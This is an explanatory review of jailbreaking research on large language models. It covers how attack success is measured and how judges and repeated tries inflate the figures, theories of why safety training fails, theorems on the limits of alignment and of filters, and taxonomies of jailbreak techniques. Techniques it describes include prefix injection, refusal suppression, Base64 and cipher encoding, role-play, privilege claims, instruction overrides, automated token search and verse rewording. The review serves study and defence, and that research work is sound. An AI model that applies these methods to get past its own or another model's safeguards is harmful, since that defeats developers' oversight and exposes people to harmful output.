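# How AI safety training is circumvented and how circumvention routes spread

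## Safety training, jailbreaks and how success is counted

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that offer them as chat assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or defrauding someone. Developers call this safety training. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Users and researchers have found many jailbreaks, some by trial and error and some with automated search.

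Research on jailbreaks bears on three questions: whether the ways around safety training are few enough to list, how they spread among users and from one model to another, and what determines whether a jailbreak still works after a developer releases a new version of the model or someone trains it further. A developer can train against every jailbreak on a short, stable list, but if the list is open-ended, fixing the known jailbreaks leaves the unknown ones in place. Much of the evidence on all three questions consists of success rates, which papers can compute in very different ways.

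### How a chat model is made

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers turn such a model into a chat assistant.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers webpages, books, dialogue, scientific papers and code, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts this material well. The resulting base model continues text and has not yet been trained to refuse. After a harmful question, it may produce an answer, five more questions or a forum argument about the question, depending on what usually follows such a question in the data.

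In instruction tuning, the developer trains the base model to respond to instructions, using a much smaller annotated dataset in which each example pairs an instruction with a good response. A fixed layout called the chat template marks which words come from the user and which come from the assistant.

Safety training uses the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In its simpler form, the developer writes or collects refusals to such requests and trains the model to imitate them. The other common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones they prefer. A learning algorithm then adjusts the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the raters preferred refusals over harmful answers, refusals score well. Developers often combine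 the two forms, and the stages overlap more than this order suggests.

Safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. Pretraining exposes a model to almost every kind of text that people put online, including minor languages, old slang, ciphers and program code, while the examples of refusal come from a far smaller collection. A trained model still refuses many requests that were not in those examples, so the training generalizes to some extent. How far it generalizes is an empirical question, and the two main theories of failure (gaps in coverage, and conflict between the aims of training) both start from it.

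### The model and the product around it

A commercial assistant rarely consists of the trained model alone. Chen and colleagues describe an AI system as a set of connected modules, often in sequence, and liken layers of defence to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which an error gets through only if it passes every layer. In a chat product, a safeguard classifier (a separate model that can block text) may screen the user's message before the chat model receives it, and another may screen the response before the user sees it. The developer may also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations and suspend accounts that show them.

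A jailbreak of a product may therefore defeat the trained refusal, the filters, or both. If the model complies but a classifier blocks the answer, the trained refusal has failed but the product has still withheld the answer. If a disguised request gets past the input filter but the model refuses it, only the filter has failed. Experiments on models with downloadable weights usually test only the trained refusal, while tests of a live service cover the model and its filters together, often without revealing which layer blocked a request. A developer can also block a jailbreak with a filter and leave the model itself as vulnerable as before.

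Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue for putting more effort into the outer layer, because developers can audit and upgrade a classifier without retraining the chat model. Their experiments measured only trained refusal in 20 open-weight models, so the results give a reason not to rely on refusal alone but don't show how well a filter would work.

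### Prompts and routes

Suppose a publisher trains an assistant never to reveal how its novels end. One user asks the assistant to play the novelist reading the last chapter aloud. Another asks for a scene in which two critics argue about the ending, and a third asks for the plot as a bedtime story told by a grandmother who has read the book. These three texts are differently worded prompts, but they share one route, role-play, because they work in the same way. A user who asks for the ending in Zulu, or with the letters reversed, takes a different route.

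The distinction between a prompt and a route matters when the publisher tries to fix a jailbreak. A patch is a change to the model's training, or to a filter around the model, that stops a known jailbreak. If the publisher blocks the word "grandmother", one prompt stops working, but other prompts can still use the same route.

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies set their own thresholds for "most". Here it would be a single wording that gets the assistant to give away most of the catalogue. Transfer means that a jailbreak found on one model, such as a rival publisher's assistant, also works on another. In an update, the developer replaces one version of a model with another. Further fine-tuning is additional training of a released model by its developer or anyone else with access.

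The number of routes depends on how finely they are classified, which is partly a matter of taste. Angell and colleagues used a benchmark with 33 jailbreak strategies, some of which combine others, while *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 11 published methods into five types.

### What counts as a success

In its simplest form, attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model gives the harmful help the user asked for, according to a specified judge. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice of judge can determine the result.

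*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), with 50 harmful requests for each model, and scored the responses with three judges. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases counted this attack as successful in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A fine-tuned classifier put its success rate at 62.7%, and a larger language model, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was, put it at 2.7%. The attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

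The outputs explain much of the gap. Of 50 final responses from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither an apology nor any help. Differences in strictness alone don't explain why the judges' results differ, though. On an attack that wraps the request in nested science fiction, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the larger language model.

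Huang and colleagues proposed that a judge should count a jailbreak as successful when the model understands the harmful question and answers it completely, as it would a harmless one. They ran 660 attack prompts on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discarded the responses with stock refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. About 22% of these met the criterion (calculated from their reported scores). Most of the labelled responses were evasion, padding or answers to a different question.

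Eight existing judging methods did badly on this set. One identified nearly every real success, but fewer than a quarter of the responses it flagged as successes were real. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring scheme, found only about 26% of the successes. Another method reached 77.88% accuracy without finding any successes, and labelling every response a failure would give the same score.

JailMeter, the judge that Huang and colleagues built, splits a response into chunks and extracts those that bear on the original question. Two further components score the extract for relevance and conciseness, and the program revises it until the combined score stops improving. A final component judges only the extract. The full procedure agreed with the human labels 97.27% of the time, compared with 87.88% for the final component without the extraction steps. The comparison favours JailMeter, since the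 same team chose the criterion and labelled the data, and some of the rival methods were built to detect policy violations instead. The diagnosis of the rivals' errors is still useful. It also suggests that the 2.7% above may be too low, because the judge used there followed StrongREJECT's written criteria and may well have missed real successes.

In the JailMeter tests, several attacks also scored much lower than originally reported, because they rewrite the request so heavily that the model answers a milder one. Small models sometimes looked safer than large ones only because they could not follow a complicated prompt.

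A judge's error rates can also differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected reported success rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first model, the reported rate is 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, the reported rate is 46%. The second model appears safer only because of the judge's errors, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both.

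Measured success rates depend as much on the questions as on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" questions on which models had complied 31% to 52% of the time without a jailbreak. Some of the questions asked how to use adult dating apps successfully or how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of the ten questions on political activities, the researchers found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such a set mostly reflects which questions it contains.

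### Counting repeated tries

Chat models usually pick each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next.

Angell and colleagues gave each of their 20 models 10,329 jailbreak prompts, generated ten responses to each, and had a language model score every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). In an appendix, they report the gap between the highest and lowest score for each prompt. Most prompts had no gap, but about a quarter had a gap of at least 0.75, and nearly one in five had scores of both 0 and 1. Some of that variation may come from inconsistent scoring, since the judge is also a language model. Either way, a single response is poor evidence about a prompt. Angell and colleagues therefore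 distinguish a jailbreak's strength (its average score over ten responses) from its success (its highest score).

Repeating a prompt raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, even though its chance on each try stays the same. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works 2% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64).

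Many papers report this at-least-once figure as the attack success rate, so the rate is a share of requests rather than attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found one comparison in which a method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the method had 392 responses per request to choose from and the rival had one. They also put the 160 questions to Llama 2 unaltered, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and got at least one "success" on 83% of them. That is close to the 88% published for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model, although the two figures came from different judges and many of the questions were harmless.

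Nguyen and colleagues ran a cleaner version, with more plainly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature. When they tried each request once on Llama 2, none succeeded. After 100 tries per request, still with no jailbreak, at least one try had succeeded for half the requests according to their strictest judge, and for 42% according to an informal reading by hand. The difference between one try and 100 matters more than the exact rates, which will not carry over to current products because the test used an old, small model and only 50 requests.

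The formula fails when the attempts are not independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that used one fixed prompt per request, temperature zero and a fixed random seed, so its hundred attempts were nearly identical. Counting the distinct responses reveals this problem. Attempts are also not independent when an attacker revises each prompt after the last refusal, since later attempts may then be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. On a live service, the developer may suspend the account before the fiftieth attempt.

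Averaging across requests also hides how success grows with repeated tries. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 2% per try. If each has a 2% chance, about 64 will succeed at least once in 50 tries. If two always succeed and the other 98 never do, the count stays at two however many tries are made. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how the chance of success varies across requests, and shows that growth over many tries depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. The ranking of attacks can therefore change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations of the text did worse than a rival attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

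*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how often all k tries succeed, rather than at least one. A prompt that works 90% of the time is almost certain to work at least once in five tries, but it works all five times only 59% of the time. An attacker who needs only one answer can ignore the lower figure. For a prompt that passes from user to user, it probably matters more than the chance of at least one success, because few people who copy a prompt will try it fifty times.

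## Theories of why safety training fails

In an influential explanation, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Other researchers have since tried to prove that some failures are unavoidable whatever their cause.

### Two proposed causes

Chat models are trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On most inputs, these objectives favor the same response. A "competing objectives" failure occurs when a prompt makes them conflict and the model's training to follow instructions or continue text outweighs its training to refuse.

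A user might tell the publisher's assistant, which must never reveal how a novel ends, to open its reply with an enthusiastic promise to give the ending. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the promise. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in the pretraining data, so the most probable continuation is the ending itself. Wei and colleagues called this prefix injection. In a related technique, refusal suppression, the user sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. Many role-play prompts work similarly, combining dense instructions about a character with a fixed opening for each reply.

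Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. For example, a large model may learn from web text to read Base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and symbols, but its safety training probably contains few requests in that form. The model can then decode and answer a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it. The theory predicts similar failures with ciphers, less common languages, unusual output formats and sensitive words split into pieces.

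The two causes need different remedies. More varied examples of refusal could narrow a gap in coverage, but a conflict between aims can persist even on inputs that the examples cover well.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which their developers have long since replaced. They took 32 harmful requests from the two companies' safety tests and presented each to the models in 30 ways, including the unaltered request. They labelled every response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of on-topic answers for some of the methods.

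| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Many unrelated requests in a row | 44% | 47% |
| Most successful role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Most elaborate combination of techniques | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then tested the three best methods on 317 more requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The most elaborate combination got GPT-4 to give on-topic answers to 93% of these requests and Claude to 87%.

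The labels did not account for answer quality, so a stricter judge like the one Huang and colleagues built would probably have found fewer successes. The 100% in the last row counts a request as a success if at least one of 28 attempts worked. Because the combinations mix techniques based on both causes, their success is not evidence for one cause over the other.

Small changes to single techniques are more informative. When the researchers replaced the injected opening with a plain greeting, on-topic answers from GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% of the 32 requests, or from about seven to two. When they reversed the rules against refusing, the rate fell from 25% to zero. Both results fit the proposed mechanism, though the sample is small.

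### Why larger models might not be safer

Wei and colleagues argued that neither cause goes away with more data and larger models. Competing objectives come from what training optimizes. OpenAI's published recipe for InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, rewards preferred responses but also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore trades off against the other aims even during safety training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) quantifies part of this trade-off exactly, giving the highest reward that any method can reach at a given distance from the original model. This limit applies to average reward, so a model close to it may still fail badly on particular prompts.

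Scaling up a model can make mismatched generalization worse, because each new ability may fall outside the safety training. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on-topic answers to 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34% of the requests.

Later measurements give this argument partial support. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports almost no correlation between the size of small models and their average attack success rate (ρ = 0.11). For two attacks that use meaningful text, larger models tended to be more vulnerable (ρ = 0.44 and 0.50), perhaps because they understood the attacks better. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a gradient-based attack needed 19.8 times as much compute against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion,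 while a set of attacks labelled JailBroken needed only 2.7 times as much.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found a stronger effect in the developer's favour. They had language models imitate human attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A better model may therefore be safer against a given attacker, at least until the attacker gets a better model too. A similar race occurs in adversarial training, where a developer trains a model on attacks against it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did on several classification tasks, though large, adversarially trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

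Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called safety-capability parity. Their example is a filter that cannot decode Base64 and so cannot flag a harmful request written in it. Parity would address mismatched generalization more directly than it would address competing objectives, since a model can interpret a harmful request correctly and still comply.

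### A theorem about rare behaviour

Safety training usually makes a behaviour rarer without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, there is always a prompt that will bring such a behaviour back.

Their framework gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour. It then writes the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

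P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt, and good safety training makes it very small. The split is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be divided into parts. The theorem depends on two further assumptions. First, the ill-behaved component's expected score must stay at or below γ, a negative number, after every prompt. Second, the two components must stay distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, the log-ratio of each new sentence's probability under P₋ to its probability under P₊ must average more than a fixed amount β, however much text came before.

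The proof works like a Bayesian update. A prompt s changes the odds between the components to

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so text typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^β per sentence. Because this growth is exponential, it overtakes even a tiny α after a few sentences, and from then on the whole model behaves almost like P₋. The theorem states that a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences is enough to bring the expected score below γ + ε, for any positive ε.

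Experiments with Llama models suggested values of 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. With log 1/α = 18 (a weight of about one in 66 million), β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. Other defences also increase the required prompt length but do not rule out such a prompt. Sampling n responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds (log n)/β sentences, and putting safety instructions before the user's text increases the required length in proportion to the length of the instructions.

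To test the mechanism, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an undesired behaviour and fed text from that copy to the ordinary chat model. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the estimate. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the base model, so they conjectured that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

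Summaries often overstate the theorem. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes it as proof that some prompt always produces undesirable content with probability 1. The theorem concerns the expected score of the next sentence, and a non-zero probability of undesirable content is not enough for it to apply. Language models normally give every possible string some probability, so almost any behaviour would meet that condition. The demanding assumption is distinguishability, which the experiments examined for attitudes such as hostility to immigration. Technical instructions for causing harm may not form a distinguishable component.

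The theorem also doesn't show how hard a jailbreak is to find. It bounds only the prompt's length, and a short prompt can be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can be hard to guess. The proof constructs the prompt by sampling from P₋, which an attacker cannot do. Wolf and colleagues had to use a fine-tuned model as a substitute, and an attacker with access only to a chat window would need another way to search.

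Two later papers address more directly how hard it is to jailbreak a model. *Mission Impossible* (2024) derives a lower bound on the probability that an attacker with limited freedom to alter a prompt finds a jailbreak. The bound rises with that freedom and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. Both quantities are hard to measure in a real model. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) treats refusal as a barrier that random changes to a prompt must overcome, and estimates the barrier's height for each model from observed success rates. The estimate applies only to random changes, so a person who understands the model may find an easier way past the barrier.

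### Limits on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. The attacker puts a harmful instruction in the puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the random choices that generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

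This in effect proves safety-capability parity for one kind of capability, computing time. The proof shows that vulnerable models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. It also assumes time-lock puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe. A further theorem covers output filters, including some that run longer than the model, but it relies on a definition of harm constructed for the proof. Matching the filter to the model also has a drawback, because a filter that powerful would itself need safety training.

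A different limit holds no matter how much computing time the filter has. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can output any finite string. They show that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that do harm when run does not, because no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do. Under a policy that fails this condition, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that robustness has limits.

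Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong on only a negligible share of what people actually ask. If outputs have a maximum length, as they do in any real product, a perfect filter exists in principle, though it may be far too slow or large to be practical. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a promise of perfect filtering, but it is little help in judging how well any particular filter works.

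Guarantees that a defence works also depend on conditions. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a defence that disturbs part of a prompt and then repairs it. It relates the chance of stopping an attack to the amount of disturbance and the number of trials, and its examples include attacks that got through. Some other defences take a vote among several altered copies of a prompt, and *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) derives a statistical limit for these. At the usual 5% significance level, certifying that a majority of all possible copies would give the same result requires at least six unanimous votes.

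### From two causes to a list of routes

Even if every jailbreak had one of two causes, the number of routes could be large. The 26 letters of the alphabet can be rearranged in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways, and each arrangement gives a different substitution cipher. A model that can apply a cipher explained in the prompt might read any of them, and all would exploit the same gap in safety training. For a developer, the number of routes matters less than whether training the model to refuse requests in some of these ciphers also teaches it to refuse in the rest. If it does, a finite set of examples is enough to cover them all; otherwise, the developer could keep patching individual ciphers without ever finishing.

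Claude v1.3 provides some evidence that training can block a whole circumvention route. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed in tests by Wei and colleagues, including ones that often worked on GPT-4. The model also refused a harmless request in the same framing, so it may have learned to refuse the framing itself. However, at least one other method succeeded on each of the 32 test requests.

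Combinations make a complete list even harder to compile. Ten techniques can be combined in 1,013 ways, if each combination uses at least two and order doesn't matter. Many of these combinations may be useless or redundant, and only experiments can show whether a defence against the individual techniques also works against their combinations. A list that is complete for one model could also be incomplete for the next, if the new model has learned to read something its predecessor could not.

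### Could the theory be wrong?

The two causes are broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Whenever a model answers a harmful request, one can say either that its refusal training did not generalize to that input or that another objective outweighed refusal.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combined three known techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and interpreted the higher success rate as support for mismatched generalization. But their own summary of the theory lists one of the techniques, educational framing, under competing objectives. Their detailed explanation was a third one, that the combined tasks overloaded the model and left too little reasoning for safety. The experiment did not vary what the safety training covered, so it cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

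The best reply to the objection that the theory only labels attacks afterwards is that it predicted results in advance. Wei and colleagues used the two causes to design attacks and to identify changes that should disable them, and those changes worked. The theory also explains why an encoding attack fails on a model that cannot read the encoding. This reply is limited because variants of several of the attacks were already circulating online. The companies also kept their safety data private, so the researchers had to infer gaps in coverage largely from the failures those gaps were supposed to explain. They acknowledged that closed models allowed only indirect confirmation.

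Researchers could run a better test on a model with published safety data. They could list the kinds of input that the model understands but the data omit, predict which would work as jailbreaks, and check whether adding examples of each kind to the data removed the failure. A jailbreak would be evidence for a third cause if it kept working on inputs that the safety training covered well, in a prompt where neither the instructions nor the likely continuation worked against refusal.

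*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes failures to training updates that concentrate in some places and leave others undertrained, so safety training could fail even on inputs it covers well. A related theory, the shallow alignment hypothesis, is that training after pretraining changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews this hypothesis and finds compatible evidence in selected models, some of it from measurements of internal representations, but no proof that safety training changes only style. The hypothesis would help explain why harmful knowledge remains available, but not which prompts elicit it.

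*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) instead proposes a single cause, an error in what training rewards. This may only restate the other two theories, since a conflict of aims and a gap in coverage can both cause the wrong response to get the higher reward. Shayegani and colleagues mention brittle statistical patterns that help a model predict but mean nothing to people. These might explain why some nonsense strings work as jailbreaks. Mismatched generalization could also explain them, since safety training rarely includes such strings, but reading nonsense is not an ability the way decoding Base64 is.

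Missing information is the candidate that fits the two causes least well. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper about models that act on a user's behalf, argues that the input often lacks the user's intent and authority, so training can teach only surface signs of them. A locksmith and a burglar may send the same question about a lock, and more training data would not help a model tell them apart from the text alone. A user can also split a harmful task into harmless requests. Shayegani and colleagues discuss this method as a limit on censoring outputs by meaning. The model answers each request as its developer intended, and only someone who sees all the requests together can see the harm.

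## Experiments on whether the routes can be listed

The length of a list of jailbreaks depends on whether it names causes, techniques or combinations. Wei and colleagues attributed the attacks they tested to two causes. A technique is a single device, such as a role or a cipher, and published lists contain from a few dozen to several hundred of them. These techniques can be combined in millions of ways. Researchers have sorted published attacks, run search programs that start without human examples, tried unfamiliar forms of text, and combined known techniques in bulk.

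### How taxonomies divide the same attacks

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted jailbreak prompts into seven families by how the text works on the model:

- Impersonation and fiction covers roles, stories and harmless-looking settings such as academic research.
- Privilege escalation covers claims that the user is an administrator or that the model's restrictions are off.
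- Persuasion covers appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency.
- Cognitive overload buries the request among other tasks or breaks it into parts.
- Encoding and obfuscation disguises the wording.
- Goal conflict sets another instruction against the refusal, as prefix injection and refusal suppression do.
- Data poisoning fills the conversation with misleading material, such as invented examples of compliance or a gradual escalation. (The term usually means tampering with training data, but these attacks change only the conversation.)

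*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also has seven types, but the two sets have little else in common. The survey classifies 34 published attacks, mostly by how an attacker produces the prompt. In "logprob" attacks, the attacker uses signals such as output probabilities to guide a search. In "LLM-based" attacks, a second language model writes and revises the prompts, and in "template" attacks, a program mutates a stock of finished prompts. "Shuffle" attacks make small edits to the text, and "multi-round" attacks spread the request over a conversation. The other two types are "strategy", for manipulative techniques that people designed, and "flaw", for weaknesses such as poor handling of some languages. The table shows where several well-known attacks fall in each scheme.

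| Attack | Giarrusso and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts | Impersonation and fiction, with goal conflict | Strategy |
| Persuasive appeals | Persuasion | Strategy |
| Ciphers | Encoding and obfuscation | Flaw |
| Languages with little training data | Encoding and obfuscation | Flaw |
| Random changes to spelling or spacing | Encoding and obfuscation | Shuffle |
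| Gradual escalation over several turns | Data poisoning | Multi-round |
| Strings found by automated search | Encoding and obfuscation, or a separate "automatic" label | Logprob |

Both schemes group ciphers with rare languages and separate gradual escalation from single-prompt attacks. Otherwise they divide the attacks differently. The "strategy" type includes attacks from at least three of the seven families, and the encoding family is spread over three of the types in *SoK*.

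In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe each attack with three labels: the kind of harm, the field of application and the attack type. Their attack types include persuasion and prefix injection, so this part of the scheme is closer to the seven families than to *SoK*. They built the scheme to generate tests, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 labelled examples to write a prompt for any combination of the three labels, including combinations that nobody had written a prompt for.

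Each way of sorting suits a different job. People who annotate conversations or build a filter have only the text, so they sort by wording. Sorting by how an attack is generated helps to compare attackers, because it shows which of them need access to a model's internals and which need only a chat window. A developer deciding what to add to safety training would want to sort by cause. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) sorts by the defence that failed. It uses four checkpoints, which examine literal wording and intent at both the input and the output. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scheme that grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, the range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use, regardless of mechanism.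 The grades help a company decide what to patch first.

The counts of techniques differ far more than the counts of families. Giarrusso and colleagues list 31 techniques under their seven families. Six of the techniques are kinds of persuasion, which they condensed from forty in an earlier study. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) extracted 912 "strategies" from a public collection of jailbreaks and applied each to 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. Nobody has shown that 31 is too few or 912 too many, because none of these studies had a rule for deciding when two techniques are the same.

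In real attempts, the families often overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model. Of the 1,364 resulting conversations, 185 succeeded. The counts for the seven families add up to 2,296, so many conversations belonged to more than one family. Success rates by family ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning, compared with 6.4% for conversations that used no technique. Encoding may have scored low only because a model of this size reads encodings badly, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64. Some of the nine tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, also had little to do with harmful help.

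The families are hard to recognize from the text, at least for GPT-5. The researchers showed it successful conversations without the final reply and asked which techniques were about to work. Even with the taxonomy in its instructions, it named on average only 26% of the families that the human annotators had marked. GPT-5 may be bad at this task, but the human labels may also be uncertain. If they are, counting the families that known attacks fall into is weak evidence of how many families exist.

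None of this work adds to the list of causes or shows that it is complete. Giarrusso and colleagues link encoding to mismatched generalization and link goal conflict to competing objectives, but they do not assign the other five families to either cause. Persuasion could plausibly belong to both, because an emotional appeal strengthens the model's tendency to help, and safety training may also include few examples of refusing such appeals.

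### What a search from random text finds

Taxonomies describe attacks that people chose to publish, and people copy one another. A search program given no examples of jailbreaks might find different attacks. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces such a program, called RAILS.

The program appends a short string of random tokens to a harmful request and improves the string by trial and error. In each round, it makes 1,024 variants by swapping tokens at random, then measures the probability that a target model would begin its reply to each with a fixed, willing opening. The best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. After 400 to 600 rounds, the program picks 100 strings from all rounds, half for their scores and half for variety, and a classifier checks which of them elicit harmful answers. For each request, the researchers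 then tried up to 20 of the strings that passed this check. The attack succeeded for 90.2% of requests on Llama 2 7B and for all requests on three of the other four open-weight models.

Nurlanov and colleagues read the strings and identified six recurring strategies: role-play, instructions that override earlier ones, imitation program code, technical jargon, disruptive formatting, and odd spelling or syntax. Disruptive formatting and instruction overrides were the most common. All six closely resemble techniques in the older taxonomies. This supports the idea that at least some of the familiar techniques exploit weaknesses in the models and are not just habits that users pass around.

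The result is less informative about whether the list is complete, because the design of the search limits what it can find. RAILS scores a string by whether it makes a willing opening likely, the same effect that prefix injection relies on. It would give a poor score to a string that led the model to answer in some other way. Half of the final strings are selected for variety, but this only partly offsets the limitation because they come from the same search. The added string is also short, often 20 tokens, which leaves no room for a story or a long series of examples, and the search never sends a second message.

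Another problem with the labels is that a string of random tokens already looks like jargon, formatting or bad spelling before any search begins, because a model's vocabulary contains many code fragments, punctuation marks and pieces of words. To check for this, the researchers could ask people to label a mixture of successful and unsuccessful strings of the same length without telling them which had worked. If jargon were equally common in both groups, it would be a property of the vocabulary and not of jailbreaks. The vocabulary is a less likely explanation for role-play and instruction overrides, since random tokens rarely spell them out.

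### New forms and old techniques

A 20-token search could hardly produce a poem. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful requests written as verse on 25 models. The 20 handwritten poems succeeded in 62% of attempts on average. The researchers also had a language model convert 1,200 harmful requests into verse using one standard instruction. These poems succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with about 8% for the same requests in prose.

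The second test is more useful than the first because it changed only the form of the requests. It also required no poetic skill. The title uses "universal" more loosely than most tests of universal jailbreaks do, since an average of 62% would fall short of a threshold such as 75% of requests. Rates varied widely between developers, and some developers' models complied with more than 90% of the handwritten poems.

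A list of techniques can have a category for a new attack and still not help developers stop it. Every taxonomy discussed above has a place for verse after the fact, whether as fictional framing, a rewording that keeps the meaning, or a form of text that safety training covers thinly. But a developer who had trained a model on examples of role-play, ciphers and persuasion would not necessarily have protected it against poems.

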